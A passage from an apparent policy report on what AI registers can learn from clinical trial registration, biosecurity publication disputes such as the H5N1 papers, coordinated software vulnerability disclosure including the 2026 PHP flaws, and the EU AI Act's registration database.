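### The journal editors' rule

Medical journals made registration normal before the law did. In September 2004 the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public register. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005. Sponsors of trials already under way had until 13 September to register them, according to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov.

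ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* reports that that register held 13,153 trials before the policy and 22,714 a month after it took effect, a 73% rise. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000. The first increase came so close to the deadline that the policy is by far the most likely cause.

The editors had no power to fine anyone, but they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted. McKernon and colleagues hope to enforce AI registration similarly, by having buyers refuse unregistered models. The comparison is encouraging for models that businesses buy, but less so for models that developers use only internally, because those developers don't need a buyer's approval.

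The rule was better at getting sponsors to register trials than at getting them to provide useful information. *Clinical Trial Registration* (Krleža-Jerić, 2005) reports that in 2005 the director of ClinicalTrials.gov found that some drug companies had left important fields empty or filled them with meaningless text. The editors responded by demanding checks on the data. Government AI registers have the same problem with uninformative entries.

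A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Under the law and a later rule, sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. That date is when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. At first, sponsors had to report results only if the FDA had already approved the products in the trial, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*

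By July 2024 the register covered more than 500,000 studies. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law does not require most of them to be registered, including first-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients. Researchers therefore register studies because of the journals' rule, funders' policies and habit, as well as the law.

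### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changes what researchers report comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015). They looked for every large trial (one costing more than $500,000 a year) of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) funded between 1970 and 2012. Sponsors rarely leave trials of this size unpublished, so missing studies were unlikely to distort the findings.

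The study covered 55 trials. Of these, 30 were published before 2000, none of them registered before publication, and 25 were published in 2000 or later, all registered before publication. Seventeen of the earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the later trials (8%).

Kaplan and Irvin then tested other explanations. Later trials might have found fewer benefits if more of them had compared drugs with effective treatments, but the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry influence should have made results look better, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and could have reported a success if their researchers had been free to choose an outcome afterwards.

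This is good evidence that naming an outcome in advance can matter, but it doesn't show that registration caused the whole fall, and Kaplan and Irvin didn't claim that it did. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running the trials. With only 55 trials and no comparison group, the study cannot separate these causes.

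The dates also make it harder to credit registration with all of the improvement. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, two of them in 1991. Their researchers registered before publication but after the trial had begun, so registration cannot have locked in their original choice of outcome. Some of the improvement may have come from stricter planning introduced at about the same time.

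The 8% success rate is also unusually low for large trials with modern standards. A 2024 review of 120 very large trials, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, found that 33 (about 28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### What happened to disappointing results

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined more directly whether disappointing results for neuropsychiatric drugs still went unpublished. It compared trials covered by the 2007 law with earlier trials that were not. All the trials had supported FDA approvals between 2005 and 2014.

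| | Trials before the law | Trials under the law |
|---|---|---|
| On ClinicalTrials.gov | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results on ClinicalTrials.gov | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Non-positive trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The first two rows show a large change. The other rows are less certain because only six trials under the law had disappointing results. If sponsors had kept hiding such trials at the old rate, there would still have been about an 8% chance that all six would be published.

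The share of positive trials in this study rose from 71% to 85%, whereas Kaplan and Irvin found a steep fall. The results are compatible because a drug that wins approval has usually done well in its trials. Still, the difference between them shows that a register's success is easier to judge by what happens to failed trials than by how many there are.

Registration has not made published articles reliable either. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the results of late-stage trials published in leading journals with those on the register, and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases. Some discrepancies may be trivial, and the journal may have the right figure. Outsiders could find them only because both accounts were public. Researchers could likewise see American agencies change their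 descriptions of AI systems by comparing one public inventory with the next.

### Late results and unused fines

Sponsors have been slower to report results than to register trials. In 2020 DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that sponsors had reported results on time for only about 41% of the US trials whose results were due.

The FDA (2026) announced that on 30 March it had sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. It found no results for 29.6% of the trials it analysed, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026), but did not say which years it had examined. The apparent improvement on the 2020 figure is a little hard to interpret, because a trial that reports two years late counts as a failure in the 2020 figure but not in the FDA's.

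The FDA has strong powers that it rarely uses. According to FDA slides, a sponsor that does not correct a violation within 30 days of a formal notice can be fined up to $10,000 a day, so a further year of delay could cost $3.65 million for one trial. Yet when the campaign group UAEM reviewed the record, the FDA had never fined a sponsor and had sent only five formal notices. It is odd that the agency sent so few, because those notices had usually worked. It has since sent more, and in October 2026 it wrote to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026).

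Much of the information missing from trial registers is not legally required. In October 2020, 30 British universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and US law required results for only four of them, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*. That count left out older trials, which a court had brought under the law earlier that year. An AI register with a narrow legal duty could have a high compliance rate and still miss most systems.

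Outsiders have done some of the checking on whether sponsors report their trial results. The FDA does not publish a running count of who has complied, so the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute keeps one, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors and lists overdue trials. It can do this because each public entry gives a completion date and shows whether the sponsor has submitted results. Nobody outside government could build such a list from a confidential registry, even if the entries were identical. Publishing only the due date and a "filed" or "not filed" mark would be enough to track compliance, and would disclose nothing about the results.

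### The five fields that drug companies wanted to hide

The closest parallel to hidden fields in an AI register is a dispute over the standard entry for a trial. In April 2005 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together companies, journal editors and researchers, who settled on 20 items. The drug industry objected to the immediate publication of five of them:

- the scientific title
- the intervention, meaning the treatment under test
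- the target number of participants
- the primary outcome
- the main secondary outcomes

For some trials, companies offered to put these items in escrow. They would file the information in a database that the public could see only after a delay, or never, though journal editors might look at it when considering an article.

Krleža-Jerić, who favoured full disclosure, examined what a register would show if the five disputed items were withheld. Of the 20 items, one is an identifying number, nine are administrative and ten describe the trial. Without the disputed five, the description would be reduced to a brief title, the disease, who could take part, the type of study and whether it was still recruiting. In her imaginary example of a breast cancer trial, a patient could find out that the trial existed and perhaps apply to join, but another researcher could not tell what it was testing. She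 also asked who would approve each request for secrecy and decide when the secrecy should end.

Two GSK executives, Rockhold and Krall (2006), replied in *Clinical Trials Registration* that this exaggerated the problem. They argued that early disclosure of the disputed items could undermine the development of new medicines. GSK also told the WHO that other companies might copy its ideas. Rockhold and Krall promised that delays would be "by exception only". GSK would delay one item, for some early exploratory trials, and its chief medical officer would have to approve each case. Rockhold and Krall suggested a review after 12 to 18 months of how often companies had used the exception.

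Escrow would have kept one benefit of registration. If a company files its primary outcome on a recorded date and the register releases it later, readers can still check whether the company changed it. But before the release, another team may unknowingly repeat the trial and expose its patients to a harm the first team has already found. And if the company never has to release the outcome, readers cannot check whether it changed.

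On 19 May 2006 the WHO decided against any delay in disclosure. Fleck's *No delayed disclosure for registration of clinical trials* reports that the WHO concluded immediate disclosure, before recruitment began, was the only way to ensure transparency and meet the ethical duty to participants. Fernández-González quotes members of the WHO team, who wrote that the arguments for delay were "neither convincing nor compelling". But the WHO's standard was voluntary, so governments could make exceptions.

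### Delayed disclosure in the United States and Europe

The United States made an exception for medical devices. Under the 2007 law, a sponsor has to register a trial of a device that the FDA has not yet approved or cleared for sale, but the entry normally stays hidden until approval or clearance. The sponsor can agree to publish it sooner.

Keeping a device trial's entry secret protects the company's plans while it is developing the device. But if the device fails its trial and the company drops it, the event that would release the entry may never happen. The failed trial may then remain hidden from the public, which registration was supposed to prevent. An AI register that kept a model's entry secret until launch would have the same gap for models that developers abandon or use only internally.

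The European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened a new trial register in January 2022 that let sponsors of some trials delay publishing important documents, including the protocol (the detailed plan), for up to seven years after the trial ended. Europe later dropped this option. Many sponsors had relied on it, according to a note by the law firm Cooley, *EMA Adopts Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023). This suggests that companies will use a delay widely if it is easy to request, though it does not directly test GSK's prediction that delays would be rare, because the EU option covered whole documents as well as fields.

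The delays also proved hard to manage. In *Update on ACT EU and CTIS* (2023), Arlett, Zanoletty Perez and Pioppo of the EMA warned that the complicated rules could lead to technical and human error. They expected simpler rules to reduce the risk of publishing confidential information by accident. Tiered access to an AI register would carry a similar risk, since every extra setting gives officials another chance to release the wrong version.

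The agency consulted the public in 2023 and received 204 responses. Industry wanted to protect commercial information, and civil society groups wanted important documents published immediately. EMA's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) abolished the optional delay, but also cut the number of documents the register publishes and still let sponsors black out confidential passages in the rest. The register no longer publishes inspection reports or the authorities' final assessments, for example. The rules apply to applications from 18 June 2024, according to ACT EU, the EU's programme for improving clinical trials.

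| Type of trial | Main fields | Protocol | Summary of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, adults only | Some when regulators decide on the application, the rest 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends | 30 months after the trial ends |
| Early-stage, involving children | When regulators decide, except some dose details | With the results | When the sponsor submits it |
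| Later-stage | When regulators decide, except some dose details in trials that combine early and later stages | When regulators decide | When the sponsor submits it |

For early trials in adults, the EU therefore still allows much of the secrecy that companies wanted in 2005. The EMA's list of fields for immediate publication includes the disease, the sponsor and the trial sites, but not the treatment or the primary outcome. The main improvement is that the rules now set the delay, and a company cannot ask for a longer one. The information appears 30 months after the trial ends, whether the drug succeeded or failed.

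### Whether the feared harms happened

GSK and other companies feared that registering trials would let rivals copy their ideas and would harm the development of medicines. Registration is now routine, and the American register has grown more than tenfold since April 2007. If publishing the treatment and the primary outcome had ruined the business of developing drugs, sponsors would probably have resisted much harder.

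Companies' compliance with trial registration is weak evidence about smaller harms from disclosure. They had to register to publish in leading journals, and later to comply with the law, so they might have registered even if it cost them money. The studies of heart and neuropsychiatric drugs counted outcomes and missing results, but neither measured copying by rivals. A company that loses its lead may never find out whether its rival read the register, a patent filing or a conference poster. Nor can anyone count the trials that companies decided not to run because they would have had to disclose them.

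European regulators evidently still worry about what competitors could learn from early trials, which could reveal the most, but they publish the same kind of information about later trials at once. The stage of development seems a more sensible basis for secrecy than a company's request. AI registers could use a similar rule, protecting a product's design before launch but not afterwards.

The benefits of disclosure are better documented than the harms, partly because researchers can count unreported trial results far more easily than stolen ideas.

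### A trial ends, but an AI system keeps changing

A trial has a written plan, a first patient and a last measurement, so a register can tie deadlines to its start and end. Most deployed AI systems have no equivalent of a trial's primary completion date. A supplier may replace the model behind a council's chatbot several times, and each change can make the register entry out of date. Trial sponsors also amend their plans, but the changes are recorded and the study will end. An AI register needs continual updates, and sponsors' poor record of meeting a single deadline suggests that these will be harder to get.

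Clinical trial registration is a better model for registering tests of AI systems than for registering the systems themselves. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare model, for example, had a clear start and end. The city could have registered beforehand which groups it would compare and how large a gap between them would make it stop. Before testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, a frontier developer could likewise register the result that would make it delay release. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues reviewed named such a result. Registering one in advance would stop a developer from changing it after seeing the score, and need not reveal any dangerous biology.

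Krleža-Jerić argued that the obligation to people who volunteer for a trial must take precedence over commercial interests. A benefit claimant, by contrast, has usually not volunteered to have software assess her, which if anything strengthens her right to know about it. But this argument concerns the people a system affects, and is of little help in deciding how much a developer should publish about a model's hacking ability.

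Trial registers and AI registers differ most in what secrecy protects. In the dispute over the five fields, the main fear was that a sponsor would lose money or its lead, and perhaps that fewer medicines would be developed as a result. Arlett and colleagues noted that such secrets tend to lose their value, and predicted that sponsors would need to black out less over time. A fixed delay before publication therefore works well for commercial secrets. But a working method for making a pathogen could harm people with no connection to the company, and it may be just as dangerous 30 months later.

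## What biology and software security show about withholding and delay

A fixed delay may be enough to protect a drug company's commercial secrets. Biologists and computer security researchers have more experience with information that could help someone hurt people. Biologists normally publish their methods in full, and have struggled the few times they tried to withhold something. Security researchers routinely keep a new flaw secret for weeks or months and then publish it.

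### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in the Netherlands had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had got a similar result. The US government had funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. The two experiments suggested that it might gain that ability.

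Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had submitted a paper with the full method to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

Both papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that people could misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board could not block publication. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld the results of publicly funded research at this stage because of the risk of misuse.

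In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk that someone would make a weapon.

The board still wanted the details to reach people who needed them. A laboratory that monitors wild birds, for example, would need to know which mutations to look for. The plan was to give authorised researchers the complete methods and publish the shortened papers in March 2012. In January of that year, 40 flu researchers also paused this kind of work. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

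### Why restricted access failed

Nobody had a system for giving researchers the missing details. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, check the applicants and their laboratories, send the documents abroad securely and deal with any leaks. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there "wasn't a good international mechanism" and that no agency was willing to do the work.

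Opposition to the redactions was also growing. After a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts that gave more information on how the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

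The board reversed its position for at least two reasons. It now thought the research less dangerous than it had seemed in December. Fouchier's revised paper made clear, for example, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. Berns said the failure to make redaction work also mattered. If the board had still considered the viruses as dangerous as before, it would have had to choose between publishing everything and keeping the methods from the scientists who needed them.

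A register with restricted access could face the same choice. The Frontier Model Forum's second tier, for example, depends on having trusted networks to receive details too dangerous to publish. If officials start building such a network only when the first alarming test result arrives, it may not be ready in time.

Nobody is known to have used the published methods to cause an outbreak, but such attacks are too rare for this to show which of the board's two judgments was right.

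### The withheld botulinum gene

The next well-known case involved a clearer plan for ending the secrecy. In *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum That Produces Type B and Type H Botulinum Toxins* (2013), Barash and Arnon of the California Department of Public Health described bacteria from a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the bacteria seemed to make a new type that the standard antitoxins did not appear to neutralise.

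Biologists who report a new gene normally put its sequence in a public database. Barash and Arnon consulted government agencies and withheld the sequence of the toxin gene they had found until a treatment was known to work. Readers could learn that the toxin existed, but no one could copy its gene from the paper.

The danger was smaller than it had looked. The sequence became public in late 2014, when government scientists described the toxin as a mosaic of two known types. *A Novel Botulinum Neurotoxin, Previously Reported as Serotype H* (Maslanka, Lúquez and colleagues, 2016) then reported that the toxin was neutralised by type A antitoxin, which doctors already had.

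Withholding the sequence was a reasonable precaution given what the scientists knew in 2013, but it also made it harder for other laboratories to check whether the precaution was necessary. The first assessment of the H5N1 papers was probably too pessimistic as well. These two cases are a good reason to give a few outside experts the withheld material early and to set a date for reconsidering the decision, though they can't show that reviewers usually overestimate danger.

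### Judging the hazard before the work starts

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) examined both cases in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, along with an Australian experiment that accidentally produced an unusually lethal mousepox virus. They argue that biosecurity rules are poorly suited to dangerous information. A laboratory can lock up a vial of virus and notice if it disappears, but it cannot recall a gene sequence that someone has copied.

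They recommend trying to anticipate a hazard before doing the research. Scientists should then consider how much the new information would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the malicious ones. This lets scientists choose whom to tell first, as well as whether to disclose at all. For instance, telling vaccine makers a month before everyone else gives them a head start with little downside.

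Fouchier announced at a conference that his experiment had worked before the board reviewed it, so redaction could protect only the method. An AI developer about to test whether a model helps with pathogens could avoid this problem by agreeing beforehand who will be told if it does and what the public will learn.

American policy has moved in this direction, though unsteadily. In May 2024 the government issued a policy requiring researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects when applying for funding, and to agree a plan for reducing the risks. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. They missed that deadline.

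The order also calls for public information about dangerous research programmes, in a form that does not compromise national security or legitimate intellectual property. Officials who carry it out will have to design something very like an AI register. They will need to tell the public which institutions do the research without explaining how to repeat it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Software researchers deal with dangerous information so often that they have a routine for it, called coordinated disclosure. In a typical case:

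1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software. If the vendor doesn't respond, the researcher can go to a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and obtains a CVE number for it, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one.
3. The researcher and the vendor settle on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days.
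4. The vendor writes a fix. It may give the fix early to large distributors, who promise to keep it secret until the agreed date. This promise is an embargo.
5. The vendor releases the fix and a public warning. The researcher publishes the technical details then or a little later.

The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes everything about a flaw at once and users have no protection until the vendor fixes it. A researcher could also tell nobody, but, as Hall and colleagues point out, someone else could still find the flaw.

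### Why a deadline speeds up the fix

A vendor has reasons to be slow. Fixing a flaw quickly takes programmers away from other work, while customers suffer most of the damage from an attack. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analysed this problem in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In a simplified form of their model, the vendor chooses a release time t that minimises

C(t) + λ × L(t, T)

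C is the cost of producing the fix by time t, which is higher if the vendor hurries. L is the customers' total loss, which depends on t and on the disclosure deadline T. λ is the share of that loss that the vendor bears, for example through compensation. Society bears C + L. Because λ is less than 1, the vendor waits longer than is best for society.

Suppose that fixing a software flaw in t weeks costs the vendor €900,000 divided by t. The numbers in this example are invented. Customers lose €4,000 a week while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers have found it anyway. If the flaw is public and unfixed, the losses rise to €64,000 a week. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, and every customer installs the fix as soon as it is released.

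| Disclosure deadline | Fix released | Cost of the fix | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 30 | €30,000 | €120,000 | €150,000 |
| Week 15 | Week 15 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €120,000 |
| Week 4 | Week 7.5 | €120,000 | €240,000 | €360,000 |

A 15-week deadline makes the vendor fix a flaw in half the time, because missing the deadline would be expensive. The threat of publication is enough, so nobody has to publish an unfixed flaw. With a four-week deadline, the vendor also works faster but can't finish in time, and attackers have three and a half weeks to use a flaw that is now public.

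Arora and colleagues found that giving vendors more time does not always lead to better fixes, and that the deadline can be shorter if some users can protect themselves without a fix, such as by switching off the faulty feature. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), a later study of real vendors, found that once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet fixed it was about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment.

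Automatic publication after 90 days is meant for flaws that the vendor can fix. If a weakness in an AI model can't be fixed, the same rule would create the risks of disclosure without its main benefit.

### How attacks grow after publication

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured what attackers do before and after disclosure. They used records of when 11 million computers running Symantec's security software had downloaded particular files. By searching these records for files that experts later recognised as malicious, they could find attacks that nobody had noticed at the time.

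"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the flaws became public. These attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Both sides of the argument about secrecy can use these findings. Publication evidently brought in many attackers who could not have found the flaws themselves. But for most of a year before that, secrecy had protected the few attackers who could find them, because their victims did not know the flaws existed. The figure of 100,000 is the largest increase in the study, and the method missed attacks that left no malicious file behind.

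### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case shows that AI has shortened the time defenders have. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a fault in how it handles running out of memory. Nobody knew how to use the fault in an attack, and each proposed fix seemed likely to break something else. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that work on a fix repeatedly stalled, partly because the security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree. The team also had no deadline, because no outside researcher was waiting to publish.

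That changed on 11 August 2026, when researchers at the security firm Calif, using AI to audit PHP, showed that an attacker could exploit the fault to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day. Fixing the fault became the foundation's top priority, and PHP released fixes for it and a related one 71 days later, on 21 October. The speed fits Arora and colleagues' model, although proof that the fault was dangerous probably mattered more than any deadline.

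The embargo failed shortly before the release, when an online forum user posted the two CVE numbers on 20 October and wrote that the flaws went back to PHP 5 and let attackers take over servers. The user later said they had not known about the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post contained no attack instructions, but Poireault (2026) explains in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that even the range of affected versions can help an attacker locate the flaw.

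Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The PHP Foundation said the video had sped up work on copies of the attack. The foundation also accused Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, of releasing it early. Attackers could then study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

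Someone may have known about the flaws before the leak. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on one of its decoy servers, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Nobody has established whether the attacker stole the details or found the flaws independently.

The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Many of these attempts would have failed, but they show how little time users now have to install a fix.

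Even so, the secrecy seems to have helped. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the embargo largely held and that early fixes for the biggest web hosts probably prevented many break-ins. He also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers still compromised 24 firewalls, as Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes a breach at a European government body in which the attackers appear to have used AI agents.

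The case also suggests that long embargoes are becoming riskier. A 90-day deadline makes sense if other people are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. With AI, a fault that experts could not exploit in 2024 became a working attack within two weeks of the start of an audit, and two teams reported it on the same day. Calif's audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, so both teams had reason to be looking at PHP that summer, which makes the coincidence less striking. But attackers can use similar tools to look for flaws.

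AI also adds to the defenders' workload. Between July and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Shorter deadlines will not help much if the people who write the fixes are busy sorting reports.

### The cryptography statement

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government had alluded to the discoveries on 2 December, when it urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

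The companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed and said they lay in the underlying mathematics. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They also said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Nobody can patch a mathematical weakness, but organisations can switch to an existing method that doesn't have it, and keeping the attack secret gives them time to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first planned. For many organisations, switching will take longer than installing the PHP fix. The attack may have to stay secret even longer, because someone who has recorded encrypted messages could use it to decrypt them years later, even if the sender has since switched to safer cryptography.

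The announcement helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers now know that such weaknesses exist and that a sufficiently capable AI model can find them. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an idea hazard. Two companies succeeded separately, which suggests that it wasn't a fluke. But most organisations would have had little reason to hurry if the companies had said nothing.

A vague warning can also do harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't easily tell a serious problem from a catastrophic one, and have to trust the companies' reassurance.

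Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without putting anyone at risk. The December decision to withhold therefore seems to have depended on who relied on the cryptography, rather than on a general preference for secrecy.

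### Which register fields resemble these cases

Some fields in an AI register are close enough to these cases for the same treatment to make sense.

| Field | Closest case | Is a fix or defence coming? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw in a system that the provider can update | PHP | Usually, within weeks or months | File at once; publish after the fix, with a deadline |
| Way around the safeguards of a downloadable model | PHP versions too old to receive fixes | Not for copies that people already have | Warn those affected; no automatic publication |
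| Methods for getting dangerous biological help from a model | H5N1 | Not by any known date | Restricted access through an existing institution |
| Overall level of hacking ability | Cryptography statement | Yes, if organisations improve their security | Publish, with advice on what to do |
| Purpose, legal basis and how to appeal | None | Not applicable | Publish at once |

If one council's entry read "known flaw, details withheld until March", it would alert attackers much as the leaked CVE numbers did. The register could avoid this by adding flaws to the public entry only after the provider had fixed them. If users could protect themselves before the fix, an earlier warning might be worth the risk.

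Coordinated disclosure doesn't suit the features and weights of a fraud scan well, because the agency may have no fix to write. A deadline would only pressure the agency to publish. If the agency replaced the model, it could safely release more about the old one, as long as the new one didn't rely on the same features.

It is harder to decide whether to publish a model's exact version, because it is as useful to an attacker who has just read about a flaw as it is to an investigator. A register may add little to this risk for software that faces the internet, because attackers can already find targets by scanning. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. But attackers can't scan for a model inside a benefits office. A government could publish the model's name and keep the exact version in the confidential part of the entry, where officials could use it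 to warn the organisations running that version before a flaw became public.

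## Who decides what stays hidden and who checks

When a register divides its entries into public and confidential parts, lawmakers usually decide what goes where for whole categories, such as police systems, and leave the details of each entry to the agency or company that files it. The filer often has the most to lose from publication, so it matters whether anyone else can check its decisions.

### The EU's non-public section

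The AI Act lists high-risk systems that providers and public authorities must register in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, the public will be able to search most of this database.

Entries for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the register, not the public one. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, only the Commission and certain national authorities can access this section. A passage from the EU AI Act's introduction, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, limits each authority to its own country's part. A German regulator who found a fault in a police tool therefore could not look up which Spanish forces had registered it.

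The hidden entries are also shorter. The table compares them with ordinary entries, using the field lists in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and leaving out two fields that lawmakers deleted in July 2026.

| Who files | Fields in an ordinary entry | Fields in a hidden entry | What the hidden entry omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | 13 | 7 | Data used and operating logic, certificate, declaration of conformity, instructions for use, optional web link |
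| Provider that judges its system not high-risk | 7 | 6 | The legal condition it relies on |
| Public authority using a high-risk system | 5 | 3 | Summaries of its assessments of fundamental rights and data protection |

It is odd that entries in the hidden section are shorter, because the public can't read them anyway. Shorter entries would limit the damage if someone broke into the database, but they also make the database less useful to regulators, who have to find out some other way what data a police tool uses.

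Providers and public authorities register AI for critical infrastructure, such as the electricity and water supply, only in national registers. The EU rule on public access doesn't apply to these registers, so a country could keep its own closed. A single European list might help a saboteur choose a target, which is presumably why lawmakers avoided one.

Register entries for tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions are also hidden by default. Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see them unless the provider agrees to publish them. A company that tests recruitment software on real job applicants can therefore keep its entry private, whereas the sponsor of a late-stage drug trial in the EU cannot.

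### Providers that exempt themselves

Like Access Now and its allies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advise the EU on privacy law, opposed the Commission's November 2025 proposal on registration. Under the proposal, providers would no longer have to register systems that they judge not high-risk, for example because a system performs only a narrow procedural task. In their *Joint Opinion* (2026), adopted in January, the two bodies warned that removing the duty would make providers significantly less accountable, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

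The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps the duty to register, although summaries of the proposal describe it as deleted. The two institutions rejected the Commission's plan and simplified registration instead (Cooley, 2026). According to the law's introduction, registration is "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

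The simplification removed two of the nine fields. One was a short summary of why the provider considers its system not high-risk. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on. It must also document its reasoning before selling the system, and national authorities can ask for that document. A job applicant could therefore read in the register that a recruitment tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not why the company thinks so.

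The other deleted field listed the countries where the provider sells the system, which would have helped regulators notice the uneven use of exemptions that Access Now's letter warned about. Without it, the database can sort exempted systems only by the provider's address, which may be far from the people the system affects. Article 49 still lists the deleted field among the fields for hidden entries, apparently through an oversight.

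Lawmakers also left the start date for registration unclear. They postponed the main rules for listed high-risk systems to December 2027, but not the article on registration. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* notes that this could mean companies had to register by 2 August 2026. They had nowhere to register, because the Commission had postponed the database. Some of the most important entries may take even longer. Systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the rules start have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

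### What American agencies can leave out

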